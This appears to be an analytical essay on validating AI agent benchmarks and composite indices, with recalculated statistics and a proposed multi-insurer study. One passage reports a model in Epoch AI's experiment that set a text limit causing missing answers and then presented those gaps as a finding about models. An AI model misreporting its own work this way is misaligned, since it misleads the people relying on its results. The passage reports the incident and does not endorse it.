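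The studies mostly analyse how many tasks or questions a model gets right. They barely cover other qualities that buyers care about, such as how often an agent asks for help when it should, or whether it gives the same answer twice. One factor dominates success rates, but that is no reason to expect it to explain these other qualities too. Nor does it justify an index like CLEAR, because no single ability makes an agent cheap, fast and accurate.

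The best argument for a single index is that it already predicts well. In Zhu's study, a plain average explained 77% of the variance in held-out economic scores, and using three factors raised this only to 81%. Some of the remaining variance is random, so no index could predict it. For a buyer cutting fifty models down to ten, an average this accurate may be enough, and it is easier to explain than three factors.

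But the 77% comes from a group of both weak and strong models, and a buyer's final candidates are usually much more alike. Suppose the prediction errors stay the same size while the candidates' scores vary less than those of the full group.

| Spread of the candidates' scores | Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| same as the full group | 1 − 0.229 / 1² | 77% |
| three quarters as wide | 1 − 0.229 / 0.75² | 59% |
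| half as wide | 1 − 0.229 / 0.5² | 8% |

An index can thus separate strong models from weak ones very well and still be nearly useless for choosing among three finalists. Zhu advises buyers to compare models released around the same time, and leaderboards to report each benchmark separately beside the index. If the insurer's finalists have similar averages, it will probably learn more about how they would handle claims from their separate results on τ³-Banking, where an agent has to follow written policies, than from another decimal place of the index.

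## Validation on simulated data and by expert ratings

Even strong correlations between benchmark scores can't show that the benchmarks measure what they are named for. That takes separate evidence, which many benchmarks lack. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched six leading conferences for papers up to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts coded the 445 papers that qualified.

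| What the paper included | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any evidence or argument that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because the reviewers counted any assessment that researchers made of their own benchmark's validity, whatever its quality. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the other papers as giving neither a rationale nor empirical evidence, so a written rationale was enough to count. The percentages are also approximate, because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (average chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

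Researchers usually start validating a new test by comparing it with an established one. But Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated, so the established test may be no better. Researchers who want to validate a whole metric suite therefore need another standard. AlShikh and colleagues used simulated agents, and Mehta used expert opinions.

### Four simulated agents

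AlShikh and colleagues compared four types of agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Chain-of-Thought reasons at length, Tool-Augmented relies on external tools, and Hybrid combines all three. Each type had 750 tasks across healthcare, finance, marketing, law and customer service, for 3,000 results in total.

A program generated the results without any agent doing the tasks. It drew them from distributions whose averages and spreads the researchers had chosen based on the literature and expert advice, then adjusted them for the difficulty of each domain and added random noise. For ReAct, for example, the researchers set an average completion rate of 82%, and the simulated rate was 79%. The paper's appendix describes experts who judge the output without knowing which agent produced it, but the experiment simulated those judgements too.

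The results therefore largely repeat the assumptions, most clearly for the Adaptability Delta, which is the gain in completion rate when an agent receives a few examples.

| Gain in percentage points | Healthcare | Finance | Marketing | Legal | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Tool-Augmented | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
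| Hybrid | 27 | 27 | 21 | 27 | 25 |

Each agent gains the same amount from examples in every domain, except where Hybrid reaches 100%. Without examples, every agent's completion rate is 4 points lower in finance than in healthcare, 8 higher in marketing, 8 lower in law and 4 higher in customer service. Twelve numbers and the 100% ceiling are enough to reproduce all 40 published rates.

Real tests would be very unlikely to produce five gains of exactly 22 points. The protocol calls for 50 tasks in each condition, so a gain like ReAct's in healthcare would have a standard error of about 9 points. Some of the rates, such as 67% and 71%, are also impossible on 50 tasks. The text gives Hybrid's average gain as 27 points, which is its gain before the ceiling applies, but the five gains in the table average 25.4.

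The business results aren't independent of the completion rates either. In marketing, the simulated improvement in conversion rate is exactly 12 times the completion rate for all four agents, so Hybrid's 93% becomes 0.93 × 12 = 11.16 points. In the other four domains, the ratio of business value to completion rate differs by less than 1% between agents, apart from ReAct in finance, where it is about 4% higher. The program calculated business value from the completion rate, so it was almost certain to support AlShikh and colleagues' conclusion that consistent, autonomous goal completion drives economic value most.

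### Conclusions that don't match the tables

Some of the conclusions don't follow even from the simulated data. AlShikh and colleagues name Hybrid as the best agent for Business Impact Efficiency and return on investment, although Tool-Augmented has a slightly higher average on both. Dividing each agent's total value by its total cost also puts Tool-Augmented ahead, 34.6 to 33.9.

The main statistical test, an analysis of variance, also can't be reproduced from the published completion rates. It compares the variation between the agents' averages with the variation within each agent's results. If the ratio of the two, called F, is large, chance is unlikely to explain the differences between agents. The table compares the published analysis with one calculated from the 20 published rates (four agents in five domains).

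| | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares between agents | 1,248.3 | 249.1 |
| Sum of squares within agents | 355.7 | 467.1 |
| Total | 1,604.0 | 716.2 |
| F | 18.73 | 2.8 |

The recalculated F is (249.1 / 3) / (467.1 / 16), or 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the published variation between agents is larger than the total variation in the 20 rates.

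A better analysis would account for the domains, since some are harder for every agent. Differences between domains make up 328.5 of the within-agent sum of squares of 467.1. Removing them leaves 138.6 and raises F to about 7.2, with a p-value of about 0.005, so the simulated completion rates probably differ between agents by more than noise.

But even a correct test would provide no evidence about the suite. The researchers gave the agents different averages, so a significant result only confirms that the program used those averages. They could also have made the result more significant by simulating more tasks.

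### Why correlated metrics prove little here

AlShikh and colleagues report that the completion rate correlates at 0.82 with the Outcome Alignment Score, which measures output quality, and at 0.89 with the Chain Robustness Score. They say these correlations validate the framework's "internal consistency".

If real agents that finish more tasks also get better ratings from independent experts, that is some evidence that both measures reflect the same underlying quality. In the simulation, however, the researchers chose each agent's averages. They gave Hybrid high averages for both completion and quality and ReAct low ones, so the two metrics had to correlate across agents.

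The 20 pairs of completion rates and quality scores in the published table correlate at 0.52. The paper reports 0.82 but doesn't say which data produced that figure. Within each type of agent, the correlation is only 0.04, so nearly all of the 0.52 comes from differences between the types' averages. Swapping the quality scores of ReAct and Hybrid would change the correlation to −0.58 without making the metrics any better or worse.

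The researchers checked that the correlations in the generated data were "reasonable" before presenting them as a finding. High correlations are also not clearly a good sign for a suite whose eleven metrics are supposed to measure different things.

AlShikh and colleagues list the synthetic data first among their study's limitations and call validation with real agents and human evaluators essential. The experiment shows that the metrics can be calculated and tabulated, but it gives no evidence that they measure autonomy, resilience or business value in a real agent.

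### What a simulation can test

A simulation is useful when the researcher knows the right answer and can check whether the method being tested produces it. *A novel method for expediting the development of patient-reported outcome measures* does this for questionnaires patients fill in about their health. It simulates people whose true scores are known, estimates those scores from their simulated answers, and correlates the estimates with the true scores, since a bad method would produce a low correlation.

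Simulated data could also have exposed the fault in Multi-Step Task Resilience, which divides successful recoveries by all tasks instead of by tasks with errors. Suppose three simulated agents each recover from 80% of their errors, but make errors in 10%, 40% and 75% of tasks. A sound measure of recovery would score them equally, but this metric would give them 8%, 32% and 60%.

Simulation can also show how large a real study needs to be. Suppose two real agents have true completion rates of 85.1% and 88.8%, like the simulated Tool-Augmented and Hybrid agents. With 750 tasks each, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 57% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the evaluator would need about 1,280 tasks per agent. An insurer could use this calculation to decide how many old claims to prepare.

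### Expert ratings of readiness

The evidence for CLEAR is better in one respect, because it comes from agents that actually ran. To assess the six agents, Mehta recruited 15 people who lead AI deployments in companies. Each reviewed results on 40 of the 300 tasks, assigned at random, and rated readiness for deployment on a five-point scale. Mehta compared their ratings with three ways of scoring the agents.

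| Score | Correlation with rated readiness |
|---|---|
| Efficacy (share of tasks completed) | 0.41 |
| Efficacy and cost | 0.58 |
| CLEAR, all five dimensions | 0.83 |

The experts rated how ready the agents seemed, and the study includes no data on how any agent performed after deployment. It therefore tests whether CLEAR agrees with expert opinion, although the abstract claims that CLEAR "better predicts production success" than accuracy does. Expert opinion may not match later success. The insurer's managers, for example, might all judge a claims agent ready and then see hundreds of its decisions overturned on appeal.

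Mehta also doesn't say what the correlations were calculated over. If each of the six agents had one index score and one average rating, there were only six data points. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.06 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and from about −0.60 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.41. With intervals that wide, the study could not show that CLEAR agrees with the experts better than efficacy does.

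The published figures suggest that this isn't how Mehta calculated them, though. Across the six agents, the equally weighted index and efficacy correlate at −0.80. If the ratings correlate at 0.83 with the index, their correlation with efficacy has to lie within

(0.83 × −0.80) ± √((1 − 0.83²)(1 − 0.80²)) = −0.66 ± 0.33

or between about −1.00 and −0.33. The published correlation is +0.41. The six agents' overall results can't have produced both figures if Mehta used the default weights and the efficacy scores in the paper.

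The p-values don't show which unit of analysis Mehta used for the correlations. Mehta reports p = 0.03 for the correlation of 0.41, which would require about 28 independent observations. None of the study's counts matches that number (6 agents, 15 experts, 40 tasks per expert, 300 tasks). Individual tasks are also an unlikely unit because Mehta measured reliability on only 60 of the 300.

There were only six agents, whatever the unit was. Hundreds of ratings could precisely measure the experts' opinions of those six, but would provide little evidence about whether the index would match expert ratings of another agent.

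### Criterion contamination

The meaning of the 0.83 also depends on what the experts saw, and Mehta says only that they evaluated "the results". Mehta quotes one expert who preferred a reliable agent that completes 70% of tasks to an unpredictable, expensive one that completes 80%. The experts may have seen some of CLEAR's metrics, because a record of a single attempt cannot show consistency over repeated runs and need not show the cost. However, the remark could also be a general opinion.

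If they did, the study has a problem called criterion contamination. Kwak (2025), in *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment*, uses the term for cases in which a test's results influence the outcome used to validate it. For example, doctors diagnose dementia partly from tests of memory and thinking. If researchers then validate one of those tests by checking whether it agrees with the diagnosis, part of the agreement is circular. Kwak adds that this can happen even when the doctor never saw that test's results, if the diagnosis relied on similar tests.

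If Mehta's experts saw a table of each agent's cost, speed, policy adherence and reliability before rating it, the 0.83 would measure how closely the CLEAR formula matches the judgment of people reading the same table. It could be high even if a metric were worthless. If a software fault had filled the reliability column with random numbers, experts who trusted the column would have marked down agents with low numbers. An index that included those numbers could then match the ratings better than efficacy alone. The rise from 0.41 to 0.58 to 0.83 could therefore come as easily from the experts having seen the metrics as from a valid index.

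If the experts saw only records of the agents' work, the 0.83 would be much more impressive. But they could then hardly have taken cost into account, and the ratings would have a different fault, which the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) calls criterion deficiency. This means that the outcome used for validation leaves out an important part of what it should cover.

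We can't tell from the experts' agreement which of these happened. Mehta reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.78, but people who read the same table tend to agree whether or not the table is right. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) makes a similar distinction by having outside experts judge each metric as well as rate the conversations it was applied to. They rated the metrics' relevance at 3.42 out of 4 on average, yet 10 of their 33 assessments recommended changing the metric's label, a kind of criticism that a single readiness rating can't reveal.

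### A fairer test of expert agreement

Researchers can prevent much of this by controlling what the raters know. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), the raters knew only that they were comparing two conversational systems for psychiatric care. They didn't know the hypothesis, which system had produced a transcript, or that the transcripts came in pairs. The researchers also removed formatting marks and information about length that might have identified the systems, and excluded anyone who had recently published on AI in psychiatry.

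Complete blinding would suit CLEAR less well, because anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know what it costs. Mehta could have divided the experts into two groups, one that saw only the agents' work and one that also saw the metrics. If the index agreed much better with the second group, the difference would show how much the agreement depends on seeing the metrics, though not whether either group was right.

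For that, the researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on the scores. This is a long-standing recommendation for hiring tests. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) advises employers to use outcomes that are reliable and free from contamination, and not to choose them for convenience. Kwak recommends outcomes measured later, since a test is less likely to have influenced them. Even then, the insurer would have to keep the agents' scores from the people who decide appeals.

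Deciding in advance what would count as failure also helps, though neither AlShikh and colleagues nor Mehta reports doing so for their suites. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) required an automatic scorer to pass a check against independent human labels before its results could count. Human raters agreed that two responses from one model and three from another were positive. The scorer found none of the first model's two and one of the second model's three. It failed the check, and the researchers left two of their hypotheses unresolved. With so few positive responses, the scorer's detection rate was also highly uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0% to 84% for the first model and 1% to 91% for the second.

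### What the readiness ratings do support

Mehta's study gives some content evidence about which metrics belong in a suite for companies, and its 15 experienced experts are a reasonable start. They put reliability first, followed by policy compliance and cost-efficiency. If they saw the metrics, the correlations would be weaker evidence, but it would still be informative that people who deploy agents cared about more than the completion rate. The low correlation for efficacy alone also suggests that they did.

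The study gives much less support to the CLEAR formula. Reliability mattered most to the experts, but its correlation with the equally weighted index is only 0.26 across the six agents. A company that shares the experts' priorities would need to change the scaling or the weights before using the index to choose an agent.

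## Validation on unseen tasks and on real work

Expert ratings like those Mehta collected show only how ready an agent seems. For stronger evidence, an evaluator can check rank transfer, which is how well the order of agents on one set of tasks matches their order on another. Another option is outcome validation, which compares the agents' scores with separately measured results of real work. Rank transfer is much easier to check because it requires only more tasks.

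### A competition with hidden tasks

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that a leaderboard is useful for deployment only if its ranking carries over to new situations. Its main evidence is a competition with 149 registered teams, analysed in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026). The agents did industrial maintenance work, such as diagnosing faults in chillers and drafting work orders. In the planning track, teams could change only the prompts that produce a plan; in the execution track, only the software that carries it out. Every agent ran on the same model, Llama 3 70B.

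Teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios about other kinds of equipment.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The teams' planning ranking stayed fairly similar on the unseen tasks, although scores fell by 11 points. Part of that fall may come from choosing each team's best public result, since the best of several attempts is usually partly lucky. The public execution ranking did not predict the ranking on unseen tasks at all, but with 13 teams the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive.

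Even perfect transfer could have produced a low correlation here. An agent that passes about 55% of scenarios has a standard error of up to 15 points on a set of 11. Suppose the teams' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and were the same on both sets. The expected correlation between public and hidden scores would then be only

10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31

which lies well inside the interval. The true differences may have been smaller still, because all the teams used the same model. The execution result is therefore a good reason not to trust that public leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether the order failed because the equipment changed or because 11 scenarios were too few to establish an order at all.

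The organisers' final ranking gave the public scores 60% of the weight in each track, the hidden scores 30%, and a measure of similarity in meaning 10%. The similarity measure had almost no effect because it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. The team that led the public execution table passed 8 of the 11 public scenarios but only 5 of the hidden ones, and it still won the competition. Another team passed 5 public scenarios and 7 hidden ones. The winner's execution score was 57.3 and the second team's was 46.4, but swapping the public and hidden weights would have put the second team ahead, 51.8 to 49.1.

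### Three tests of transfer

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes a controlled study with three tests of transfer, from mild to severe:

- Held-out scenarios: rank the agents on a random part of a benchmark, then on the rest.
- Transfer between subsets: rank them on five kinds of task and test the order on the sixth, for example from chillers to hydraulic pumps.
- Changed wording: rephrase the requests, rename the machines, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, without changing the right answer.

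The paper also lists four results that the study should find, and promises to declare its own position refuted if it doesn't find them.

| Expected result | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| The rank correlation is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests | rankings transfer well enough |
| In at least 10% of random splits, agents from the top three drop out of the top five | recommendations would not change |
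| Higher average scores go with more variable results on new tasks (correlation above 0.2) | strong agents are not especially unstable |
| The top ten by the paper's own ranking score overlaps less than 0.85 with the top ten by average score | the new score gives the same advice |

The paper usefully states what would refute it, which is unusual for a position paper, but two of these thresholds are easy to meet. The overlap in the last row is the number of agents on both top-ten lists divided by the number on either. If the lists share nine agents, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing one agent is enough to meet the threshold. Measurement error alone could meet the 0.85 limit in the first row. If each set of tasks measures the agents with a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation will be about 0.80 even when the true order is identical. Before attributing a low correlation to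 poor transfer, the study should measure how well two random sets of the same kind of task agree, then look for a drop below that level.

The ranking score in the last row is meant to reward agents that hold up on new tasks:

PV = α × average score − β × spread of ranks across the three tests − γ × spread of scores across scenarios

PV stands for predictive validity. The formula is another composite index, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* leaves its weights and final form open until there is data to fit them.

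The two penalties can behave oddly in ways that fitting the weights can't correct. The spread of ranks penalises an agent for moving up as well as down, so one that ranks eighth, second and first on the three tests loses more than one that ranks eighth every time. For the spread of scores, the paper uses the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If each scenario is a pass or a fail, that gap is 1 for an agent that passes 70% and 0 for agents that pass 80% or 20%. The formula would then penalise the 70% agent for inconsistency but not the 20% agent.

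The paper's other evidence is mostly about scores rather than ranks. On one maintenance benchmark, an agent's pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. That gap matters to anyone who would use the agent on motors, but if every agent loses 40 points on motors, their ranking stays the same. Bandel and colleagues did compare rankings, and found rank correlations between benchmarks ranging from 0.32 to 0.85. If each correlation covers all 15 combinations of agent and model, the 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.23 to 0.72, so some of the variation between the correlations could be due to chance.

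### Rankings that survive a smaller benchmark

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026) seems to point the other way. It examines whether an evaluator can run only some of a benchmark's tasks and still rank agents correctly. The data cover eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

The method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, since a task that all agents pass or all agents fail doesn't show which agents are better. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Ndzomga chose the tasks using some agents' results and then tested the selection on other agents, including agents in new scaffolds and agents released later.

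With the best selection method for each benchmark, agents' rankings on the reduced set correlated with their rankings on the full benchmark at 0.90 to 0.96, whichever agents Ndzomga held out. Predictions of their actual scores were much less reliable, explaining 90% of the variance when one agent at a time was held out, 65% when a whole scaffold was held out and 54% when a random fifth of the agents were held out.

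Predicted scores can be wrong while the ranking is right, because an error shared by all agents doesn't change their order. Suppose the reduced set predicts scores of 40, 50 and 60 for three agents that really score 60, 70 and 80. The predicted order is correct, but the share of variance explained is 1 − 1,200/200 = −5, which is far worse than predicting the average real score for all three. A milder case occurred on Online Mind2Web, where the explained variance was negative for new scaffolds while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

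But these high correlations overstate rank transfer, because the full benchmark includes the reduced set. An agent that gets lucky on the 28 airline tasks in τ-bench's reduced set is also lucky on more than half of the full set of 50. Ndzomga publishes how strongly results on single tasks correlate, so we can estimate how well the reduced set would predict results on only the tasks it leaves out. The estimates in the last two columns assume that results on all tasks in a benchmark have the same variance and that every pair of tasks is equally correlated.

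| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Published correlation with the full benchmark | Calculated, full benchmark | Calculated, remaining tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| τ-bench airline | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The calculation comes close to the published correlations, so its assumptions seem reasonable. On Terminal-Bench, the order would carry over almost completely to the other tasks. On the τ-bench airline tasks and CORE-Bench Hard, it would carry over about as well as the planning order did in the competition.

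Several factors could explain the remaining difference between the two studies. Ndzomga's reduced sets come from the same benchmark as the tasks they are used to predict, while the competition's hidden scenarios involved new equipment. Ndzomga's agents also run on many different models and so vary more in ability, and most of the reduced sets have far more than 11 tasks. None of these factors would help the insurer use a ranking of agents on airline bookings to predict their ranking on claims.

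Ndzomga argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores because many distortions don't change the order. This holds when a distortion affects every agent alike, but the faulty airline check in τ-bench helps agents that often refuse, so it can change the order. The method is useful for ranking many new agents cheaply on a leaderboard. For the six benchmarks with both cost data and enough medium-difficulty tasks, it saves about $447 per agent at median prices.

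### Randomised trials with developers

Rank transfer compares one set of test scores with another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges that none of its tests would show whether highly ranked agents cause fewer incidents or false alarms, or whether operators overrule them less often.

The best-known attempts to measure AI's effects on real work come from METR (2026), an organisation that studies what AI models can do. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The outcome was the time each task took.

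| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI slowed the programmers down in early 2025 and probably sped them up later in the year, but the later estimate is unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. These choices probably removed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was larger. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

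The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the later trial and estimated that the speed-up from AI was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. A single average for the effect of AI therefore hides differences between people and between tasks.

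Neither trial can show whether benchmark scores predict productivity, because both compared work with AI to work without it instead of comparing agents with different scores. AI models scored higher on benchmarks in late 2025 than at the start of the year, and the original programmers' results also improved, but much else changed over that time, including the programmers' experience with the tools.

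A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer. It asked every participant to speed up the same model-training script, with up to eight hours of active working time, and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everybody had an AI model and nobody chose the task, the design avoids the worst problems of the 2025 trial. But it covers only one task and two models, so a benchmark that ranked the models at random would have had a 50% chance of agreeing with the result.

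### Work judged by the people who would use it

Another approach is to ask the people who need the work whether they would accept it. SWE-bench counts a software fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues in which project maintainers would have rejected half of the fixes that passed.

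An average like this shows that the score overstates how much usable work an agent does, but not whether the score ranks agents wrongly. If maintainers rejected half of every agent's fixes, the order would stay the same. But suppose agent A passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept 45% of those fixes, while agent B passes on 50% and they accept 60%. A then produces usable fixes for 27% of tasks and B for 30%, so the benchmark ranks them in the wrong order. Testing for this requires acceptance rates for each agent, and some human-written fixes mixed in with the agents' fixes, because maintainers reject people's work too.

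In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI applied a similar standard to its own jobs, judging models' work on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research as it would judge an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models.

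The 65% depends on which tasks remain in the set. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually does it well enough, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but if evaluators remove every task a model masters, the average will understate how much of the job AI can do.

Epoch AI's own capability index offers a rough comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the work study covered six models and 11 tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Opus 5.5 for first place on the index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which were level. So GPT-6 Astra led on both measures, and Fable 5.1 did at least as well on the work tasks despite a lower index score. With only six models, though, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 before chance became an unlikely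 explanation. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of another six models met the standard, including the two at the top of the index, so an index can rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough.

The same caution applies to the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 domains. According to a reader's comment below Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent automated 2.5% of the work, and GPT-5 automated 1.7% but scored 57% to 58% on a set of cognitive tests. Those results are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents. Even in 2025, the gap between GPT-5's scores showed that the freelance work was harder than the tests, which doesn't mean the tests ranked agents badly.

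In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work on a professional task with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. The leaderboard version that Zhu analysed compares models with each other. The evidence about rankings is better for that version, since Zhu could predict its scores well from other benchmarks. But judges don't have to use the work they compare, so a GDPval score is closer to an expert rating than to a business result.

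### Research speed at AI companies

AI companies use their own agents heavily, so their research should speed up if capability scores reflect useful work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

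Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work while progress stays steady, for instance because each improvement is harder to find than the last. But neither statement validates the index. A steady rise in the index shows steady progress only if the index measures progress well, and a validation study would have to test whether it does.

METR's study of Anthropic also uses benchmark scores as the outcome, so it can't show that those scores predict useful research. A METR team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks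 are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Why outcomes are hard to use

#### Few agents

As in Mehta's study, the number of agents limits the evidence, however many tasks they do. The uncertainty of a correlation r from n agents is easiest to calculate after a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

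z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.6 between agents' scores and their results at work, and a buyer wants to rule out a true correlation as weak as 0.3. On Fisher's z scale, these are 0.693 and 0.310, which are 0.383 apart. The 95% confidence interval excludes 0.3 only if 1.96 / √(n − 3) is smaller than that gap, where n is the number of agents, so the study needs at least 30 agents.

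| Agents | 95% interval around an observed 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

This calculation assumes that the agents are independent. Thirty agents built on three models would supply much less information.

#### Only good agents go to work

A company deploys the agents that did well in tests, so it never learns how the others would have done. Psychologists call this range restriction, and know it from hiring, where employers can observe the performance only of the people they hired. If ρ is the correlation among all agents and u is the spread of scores among deployed agents divided by the spread among all agents, the expected correlation among the deployed ones is

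ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With a true correlation of 0.7 and deployed agents that vary half as much as all agents, this gives 0.35 / √(1 − 0.49 + 0.1225), or 0.44. The benchmark looks much weaker, although it is just as good as before. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the correlation differs from zero, a study needs about 14 agents if the correlation is 0.7 and about 39 if it is 0.44.

An evaluator who knows both spreads can invert the formula to estimate the full correlation. This estimate assumes that the relationship is linear with the same scatter everywhere, which nobody can check for weak agents that were never used on real work.

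#### Models change before the results arrive

A patient may appeal against a rejected claim months after the decision, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and has already had to test its successor. A study of appeals against one model's decisions would therefore be out of date by the time the insurer could use it. A study of a metric could stay useful for longer, but researchers would have to show that the relationship between scores and outcomes held for several generations of models.

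#### Users and workflow affect the outcome

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems did well in tests but disappointed in use. One was a widely deployed sepsis prediction model that missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients. The collection can't show how often this happens, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose the cases for the mismatch. But it supports the paper's main point that a system's usefulness depends on who uses it, for what and where. For example, if the insurer gives its best agent to its least experienced team, that agent may appear to do worse than a weaker one used by a more experienced team.

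The choice of outcome also matters. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed (how much less time their tasks took) and value (how much more useful the results were to them and their team). The two can differ, for instance when people use AI to quickly do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent helps the insurer's staff write twice as many letters in the same time, it doubles their speed, but patients may not have needed the extra letters.

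### A study that could work

The insurer can't validate a metric suite alone, because it will never use 30 agents. Six insurers could do it together by testing eight agents each. The 48 agents should run on as many different models as possible, and some should be cheap or old enough to score badly. Each vendor would promise to keep its model and scaffold unchanged until the study ended. An outside organisation would calculate the suite's scores in advance and keep them from the insurers' staff, so that the scores couldn't influence how the staff judged the agents' work.

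#### Decisions that reach no patient

In the first stage, each agent recommends decisions on the same 400 new claims at its insurer, while staff handle those claims as usual. Nobody acts on the recommendations, so bad agents can be included without harming patients, and range restriction doesn't arise. Two experienced adjusters determine the right decision on each claim without seeing the agents' recommendations, and a third decides when they disagree. Because the eight agents share the same claims, the adjusters judge 400 claims per insurer instead of 3,200 recommendations.

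Using fewer claims also weakens the correlation, because it makes the outcome noisier. Suppose the agents get 88% of claims right on average, their true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the suite's index correlates with those true rates at 0.7.

| Claims per agent | Standard error of each agent's rate | Expected correlation | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
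| 100 | 3.2 points | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 1.6 points | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The intervals in the table come from calculating the correlation within each insurer and then combining the six results, so that agents don't look better just because their insurer has easy claims. This makes the estimate somewhat less precise. A single group of 30 agents contributes 30 − 3 = 27 to Fisher's formula, while six groups of eight, or 48 agents in total, contribute only 6 × (8 − 3) = 30.

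#### Decisions that count

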